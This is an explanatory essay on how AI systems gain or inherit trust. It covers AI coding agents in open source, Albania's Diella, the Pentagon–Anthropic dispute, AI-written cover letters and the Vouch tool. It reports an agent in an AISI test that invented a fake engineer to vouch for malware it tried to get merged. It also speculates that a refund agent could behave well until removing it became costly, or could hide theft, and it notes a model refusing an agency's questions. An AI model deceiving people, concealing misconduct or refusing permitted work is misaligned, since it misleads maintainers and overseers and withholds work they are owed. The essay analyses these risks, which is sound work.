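Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not behaved as its developers intended. It also found that the model had stayed focused on its assigned task and was not pursuing goals of its own. An agent can therefore try to win trust by deception simply because it needs someone's approval for the next step of its task.

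### Why useful code got in

Gritun's changes needed very little trust because maintainers could test them. The agent in AISI's test also began with a change that looked useful. But once Demir had found the malware, the agent was asking the maintainer to believe two strangers over the evidence, and adding more voices to the argument could not make the code safe.

Software can do some of the checking. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how maintainers can require automatic tests, so that an agent has to fix a failing change before anyone can accept it. Maintainers then get more changes that work but don't fit their plans. Rathbun's pull request shows that even useful code may not be enough, since Matplotlib's maintainers also wanted to train new people.

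Maintainers still have to spend time checking contributions. If each of Gritun's 103 requests took 15 minutes to review, maintainers spent almost 26 hours on them. Open Source For You reports that low-quality AI contributions are already flooding some projects, and in response some maintainers now require newcomers to find someone who will vouch for them.

### One refusal is not a rule

The failure at myNetwork is weak evidence about how often such an attack would succeed. Even if nine in ten such attacks worked, there would be a 10% chance that the one we saw would fail. Other attempts may also have gone unnoticed. AISI discovered this one on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

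Demir found the malware because he was looking for a project to improve, and he had the skill and patience to investigate his doubts. The creator might have caught it without him, but AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

The agent was also in a hurry. Its accounts had no long history of useful work, and the code it wanted accepted contained malware that a student could find. An agent that had spent its first two weeks as Gritun did could have answered Demir's warning better by pointing to accepted changes elsewhere. If it had then hidden a subtler flaw, fewer people could have found it. Jia Tan combined real work with a hidden attack, which none of these three agents did.

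The agent lost a few replaceable accounts when it failed. Infobae reports that its run ended because it reached its time limit, but a criminal's agent could move on to another project. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

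## Trust that AI systems inherit from their makers

The agent in AISI's test had to invent a German engineer to get any support for its code. An AI system that a company installs for its own staff rarely needs to do anything like that. Suppose a firm adds an AI assistant to its accounting software over a weekend. On Monday, the assistant can read every invoice, and when it flags a bill as suspicious, the clerk holds back the payment. She has never seen it work before, but she trusts it because her employer chose it and a software company she has heard of sells it.

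Inherited trust is trust that people give to an AI system because of who made it, sells it or installed it. It is reasonable for a clerk to trust an assistant that her employer bought. If the assistant makes mistakes, her employer will have to fix them and the seller may lose a customer, so both had a reason to check it first.

However, each of them may have left the checking to someone else. The clerk assumes her managers tested the assistant, the managers assume the seller did, and the seller may have relied on the company that developed the underlying model. Sorokin's introductions had the same weakness. The seller may also have earned its reputation with a different kind of product. A firm that has sold dependable payroll software for twenty years has shown that it can write programs that follow fixed rules, but this is weak evidence about a model that composes its own answers.

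The criminals who robbed Arup also used trust that belonged to someone else, but they had to keep their victim from contacting the real finance chief. Here the owner of the trust has agreed to lend it, so if the clerk rings her finance director to ask whether the assistant is genuine, he will say that it is.

### A billion users and a one-dollar offer

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. Little of the early growth can have come from trust in OpenAI, because few people outside the industry knew the company. ChatGPT was free, and people could judge for themselves whether its answers were useful.

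Government offices are a better example of inherited trust. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for one dollar. An official who found one of these chatbots on her computer that autumn could assume that her department had studied its record, which she had probably not done herself.

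Figures like these measure how far AI systems have spread, not how much power they have. In a government office that buys road repairs, an AI system has access if it can open the bids. If it ranks the bids and an official considers the ranking, the office is using it. It has authority to decide only if its choice takes effect without anyone's approval. Most of the 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, perhaps for a recipe or a covering letter, without giving it authority to decide.

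An AI system can gain authority through use without anyone deciding to give it any. If an official accepts the system's ranking of bids in 199 out of 200 tenders but reads the bids closely in only a few, the system is in effect awarding most of the contracts.

### Using AI without trusting it

The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). Yet 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

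These answers are less contradictory than they look. Someone asked about AI in general has to choose which use to consider. She may think of medical diagnosis when she answers the question and of spell-checking when she uses the tool. An employee may also distrust a system but rely on it because she trusts the employer who installed it. Surveys limited to questions about AI would miss this trust in the employer, which may account for much of the reliance on AI in offices.

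The survey ended about eighteen months before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

### A new model in an old account

An AI system can also inherit trust from its predecessor. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent approve refunds of up to 200 dollars. The agent has handled 50,000 of them with few mistakes, and the staff stopped double-checking its decisions long ago. The developer then replaces the model behind the agent. The new model has never handled a refund, but it keeps the same name, login and 200-dollar limit, and the staff still don't check its decisions.

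Common faults would soon show. If the new version gets one refund in 20 wrong and the shop handles 100 a day, it will make about five mistakes on the first day. Rare faults take much longer to rule out. To be 95% sure that fewer than one refund in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the shop needs to see about 30,000 in a row without such a failure, which takes 300 days. If the developer replaces the model every four months, no version will be in use long enough to earn that much trust. The shop will always be relying partly on the record of earlier versions, or on the developer's word that the new one is at least as good.

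The shop could run the new version on old refunds first, or cut its limit to 20 dollars for a few weeks, but only if someone there knows about the change.

### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025, Diella was a chatbot that helped Albanians use their government's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet and oversee all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Parliament approved the new government a week later, after watching a recorded speech in which Diella said that it had no personal ambitions or interests.

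Nothing Diella had done as a chatbot showed that it could judge a tender, but Rama, as prime minister, didn't need to convince the public that it could. His decision got Diella much further in a week than candidates have got by asking voters to support AI directly. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes two candidates who promised to let software guide them. One won 99 of about 36,000 votes in northern England in 2023, and the other won 327 of about 11,500 when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. The voters may have been rejecting the men rather than the software.

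The trust Diella inherited from its makers got it at least a title, that of minister in Albania's government. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. AKSHI, the government's information technology agency, runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

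By then, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI itself. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The authorities have also ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

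Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to break the rules. The investigation still undermines the main argument for it, Rama's claim that it is immune to bribes. That is true of any program, but the people who maintain one can be bribed. Kayser-Bril had warned soon after the appointment that someone could alter the code or the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. A corrupt official who would otherwise have to explain a strange decision could then attribute it to a program that nobody can inspect.

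Diella kept its title after the scandal. In a separate challenge, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026, and Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees stayed in force.

The court published its full reasons a month later, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The judges described Diella as a tool for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. Using AI could not create or transfer public powers, and responsibility always stayed with the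 official or public body that the law had given the task to. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Diella survived the challenge partly because it had never legally become a minister. On 17 November 2026, the news site 24 Orë still called it a minister in *Më pak burokraci*, which covers a video of Diella presenting a new centralised procurement system. Fourteen months after the announcement, Diella could speak for the government, but there was little evidence that it decided anything.

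### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude received less ceremony than Diella but did more work. US government agencies were already using it when Anthropic and the Department of War fell out over contract terms. Anthropic publicly insisted on keeping certain limits on how the government could use its models. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* identifies the disputed uses as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

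On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation let the government bar its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products. A company with no part in the dispute might therefore have to remove Claude from its work.

Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The table draws on the law firm's account and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

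| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
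| Result | Court blocked the designation permanently | Designation stands |

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, which is striking because they worked from the same facts and record. They also reached different results, but that is easier to explain because the second law is broader. The appeals court decided, two to one, that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

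Some of the evidence was about Claude, which had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department said it feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Other evidence was about Anthropic, which had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusal problem, but Claude could not have settled the contract dispute by doing good work, because that dispute was with Anthropic.

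The majority was also concerned about Anthropic's influence over the model. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, the judges gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anyone who depends on a model also depends on whoever can change it. This is true of the shop with the refund agent too, though the shop has much less to lose than a military customer.

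In November 2026, the second designation was still in force and Anthropic was challenging the ruling. The effect on contractors is less clear. Mondaq notes that they need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer instructs them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors on defence programmes to treat the order as already in effect.

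### When it becomes expensive to take trust back

Inherited trust is the fastest way for an AI system to reach many people, because one decision by an employer or a minister can apply to thousands of them. But the system does not control whether it keeps this trust. For example, Hegseth's signature was enough to begin removing Claude from defence work.

Hegseth had argued that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option, yet the department's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic was 30 September, almost seven months later. Some of that delay may have had legal or administrative causes, but it still suggests that the department and its contractors could not stop using Claude immediately.

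Removing an AI system usually costs more the longer it has been in use. Suppose a system saves a company $1 million a year, and the company then discovers a fault that it expects to cost $1.5 million a year. It would be $500,000 a year better off without the system. If it finds the fault in the first month, removing the system might cost $50,000, because the people who used to do the work are still employed there. The company would recover that in about five weeks. Three years later, those people have left, and replacing them might cost $4 million, which would take eight years to recover. Many managers would then keep the faulty system.

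A second supplier makes it easier to remove an AI system. The Department of War had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, so it could exclude Anthropic and still use AI. But competition doesn't reduce dependence on AI as a whole, which is the main concern in the argument about gradual handover. To stop using AI altogether, a customer needs people who can still do the work. The Albanian court said that officials must be able to suspend an AI system if someone may have tampered with its data. They can do so safely only if staff still know how to judge a tender by hand.

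Dependence protects an AI system's position even after people stop trusting the system. A company that would lose too much by removing a system will keep following its recommendations. The maker also benefits, because it can raise its prices or change the model while its customers have no alternative.

It is less clear that a system could use this position against its own maker. If the refund agent began sending money to accounts it chose, the shop could close its login within minutes of noticing, even if staff then had to process refunds by hand for a month. The agent's best chance would be to behave well until closing its login would cost the shop more than the theft, or to hide the theft.

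## What happens to trust when good writing is cheap

A newcomer with no famous maker, employer or friend can still write a good letter. A letter about the reader's own problem used to take some effort, so it suggested that the writer was serious. A language model can now write one in seconds. If readers notice, they should trust letters less and give more weight to evidence that is harder to produce, such as a work history or a recommendation from someone they know.

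### A minute and a half of effort

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250 each, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 applications can arrive within minutes, so employers value any information beyond the price.

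To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model compare each letter with the job advert and give it 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the applicant understood the goal and offered a plan, and four covered general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, but a letter almost identical to another from the same worker got no tailoring points. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

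Before ChatGPT, a tailored letter signalled how long an applicant had taken, which employers couldn't see directly. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the advert and writing, but the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when she took longer. Hired workers who had taken longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the last four months of the data, in 2024. Each dollar figure is the price cut that would have improved an applicant's chances as much as a letter or reputation one standard deviation better.

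| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a better-tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Did a higher letter score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a worker's cover letter. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that took workers longer tended to score lower. The time a worker spent on a letter still predicted good work, but employers could no longer tell from the letter how long it had taken.

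The headline of Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* overstates the decline in these figures, since a tailored letter kept more than half its value. AI may also not explain the whole rise in the value of reputation. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and the site ranks them mainly by reputation and past performance. Employers with more applications to read may simply start at the top of the list, which favors applicants with strong reputations.

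### A simulated market without letters

Those results describe what happened on the site. To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from the letters and everything else stayed the same.

| Group of workers | Simulated change in hiring rate |
| --- | --- |
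| Ablest fifth | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| No previous jobs on the site | −6.7% |
| Best reputations | +2.2% |

Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers can't tell that they are better than cheaper ones. The average winning price falls by 5%. Workers as a group are 4% worse off, while employers are very slightly better off, because lower prices more than make up for weaker work. Employers would therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

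In this model, reputation is a poor replacement for the letters. Workers' reputation, country and how quickly they apply together explain only about 3% of the differences in their ability. So an established freelancer could gain from the change without being any better than the beginner who loses the job.

The simulation is better evidence of what letters used to contribute than of what the market will look like. It is more extreme than what happened, since real letters kept some of their value. It also uses the time people put into their applications to measure ability, so it may underrate good programmers who hate writing letters, and it leaves out any help AI gives with the job itself.

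### Honest writers lose too

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site around the launch of the letter-writing button. It used 5.8 million applications and measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the advert. The link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, and the decline began within a month of the launch.

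It fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see who had used either tool. A freelancer who still wrote every letter herself probably got less credit for it because other applicants were using these tools.

The link between reputation and hearing back strengthened by 22%, but the link between reputation and getting the job hardly changed, which fits poorly with Galdin and Silbert's results. The two studies may differ because Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023, when employers had had only five months to adjust. Cui and colleagues also mostly compared each worker with herself at other times, which provides little evidence about how employers choose between a veteran and a beginner.

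Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or the share of jobs completed. Employers have changed how they choose whom to talk to, but so far there is no sign that the market as a whole works worse.

### Needing someone to vouch for you

Open-source maintainers have a similar problem with code. On 5 February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto created Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted person has approved. Hashimoto wrote that AI had removed the natural barrier that let open-source projects trust newcomers by default.

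Under the basic rule, a trusted contributor vouches for a newcomer by commenting on the project's page. Trusted contributors can also block someone who behaves very badly by "denouncing" them. Willison (2026) points out in *Vouch* that each project decides who can vouch and on what grounds. In a later post, mitchellh announced that an organisation could keep one list for all its projects and name the people allowed to add to it.

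Vouch gained 3,024 stars on GitHub within eleven days, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms (2026). Stars measure interest rather than use, and SoftwareSeni's *What GitHub and the OSS Ecosystem Are Building to Protect Maintainers* describes Vouch as an experiment on trial at Ghostty, Hashimoto's own project.

The rule would have hindered Kai Gritun, because the agent would have needed someone in each of its 95 projects to vouch for it. The rule probably would not have stopped Jia Tan, because Lasse Collin would have had good reason to vouch.

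One objection is that the rule shuts out honest beginners, who are least likely to know anyone in the project. Sinan Can Demir, the student who found an AI agent's malware in myNetwork, was looking for a project because he had no record. If myNetwork had required a vouch even for comments, he might have been unable to post his warning, though the rule would also have kept the agent out.

A project's maintainers could vouch for beginners who seem sensible when they introduce themselves. But an AI can write a good introduction as easily as a cover letter. A small first task would be better evidence, but checking it takes time that maintainers are trying to save.

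Projects can also share their lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains, so a beginner or an attacker might need to win over only one of them. If 100 projects accept each other's vouches, and each independently has a 1% chance of being fooled by a particular attacker, that attacker has a 63% chance of getting into all 100.

One programmer has already built an index that collects public Vouch lists and scores each person. A vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with many stars, and the next step is to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically, according to rosslazer in *Show HN*. Since merchants sell stars for as little as 10 cents each, someone could set up a project, buy stars for it and vouch for himself.

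### One credential per person

Another approach is to limit how many identities each person can have. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real people without revealing who they are.

In such a system, a body such as a government office checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then issues one. When she joins a website, her phone uses the credential to produce a code for that site. If she tries to open a second account there, the site gets the same code and can refuse her. Another site gets a different code, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

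At least one system of this kind was running before the proposal. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began issuing credentials widely in 2023 to people who let a device scan their eyes.

Personhood credentials would make it much harder for one party to run many accounts. Verifying 10,000 Facebook accounts by phone costs about $1,800, at 18 cents each. If Facebook required a personhood credential instead, someone who wanted that many accounts would have to find 10,000 people willing to lend theirs. Paying each of them the $6.24 that some Amazon sellers paid their reviewers would cost $62,400, which many spammers couldn't afford but a government could.

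A ban would also be harder to escape. MJ Rathbun's anonymous owner, for example, would have had to borrow someone else's credential to restart the agent under another name.

But a credential can't show who is typing. A person can open an account honestly and then let an AI run it, in return for money or because the AI is useful to them. The owners of Rathbun and Gritun could have done this. Frequent checks that the owner is present would make lending an account less convenient, but the owner could still pass each check and hand the account back to the AI.

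A credential also doesn't show whether its holder is honest. Whoever was behind Jia Tan could have got one, and Collin would have learned only that Tan's account belonged to some real person.

### Readers who still trust good writing

Freelancer.com and Vouch support the general idea that other kinds of standing become more valuable when text is easy to produce, but a good deal of evidence suggests the claim doesn't hold everywhere.

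Many people still trust fluent text. After the button appeared, employers on Freelancer.com who had no recent hiring experience gave tailored letters 28.5% less weight, while experienced employers gave them 51% less. Hackenburg and colleagues' volunteers could rarely tell an AI's false claims from its true ones, but they had less reason to be careful than an employer, who is left with unfinished code if she chooses badly.

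Some writing can also become more valuable when good text is easy to produce. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters that people had written themselves. An honest writer benefits only if the recruiter can tell which letters were written without AI.

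AI might even make letters more informative. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that it can either blur the differences between candidates or reveal skill more clearly, depending on the conditions. If the most able people also benefited most from AI, their letters would stand out more than before. On Freelancer.com, however, AI most improved the letters of workers whose earlier ones were the most generic. But workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get the job, so some useful differences remained.

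Other kinds of standing can be forged too. If a good reputation is worth $46 to an applicant instead of $28, she has more reason to buy fake ratings. The claim is most convincing for standing that remains hard to fake, such as the word of someone who has worked with the newcomer and would be embarrassed to be wrong.

### Who benefits from stricter entry

Any rule that requires people to have standing before they are admitted favours those who already have it. The loss of cover letters had the same effect in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

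AI products from established makers could gain in the same way. Vouch lets each project decide its own grounds for approval, so a project could vouch for a large AI company's official coding agent and let every copy of it submit changes. A student with a better fix, or a small developer with a better agent, would still have to wait to be noticed. The project would have some reason for its choice, since a large company can be held to account in a way that an anonymous agent's owner cannot.

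Stricter entry also makes existing accounts more valuable. An attacker gains little from taking over an old account if anyone can contribute. Once newcomers need someone to vouch for them, attackers have a reason to steal or buy accounts that have already been vouched for, including those whose owners may not have contributed for years.
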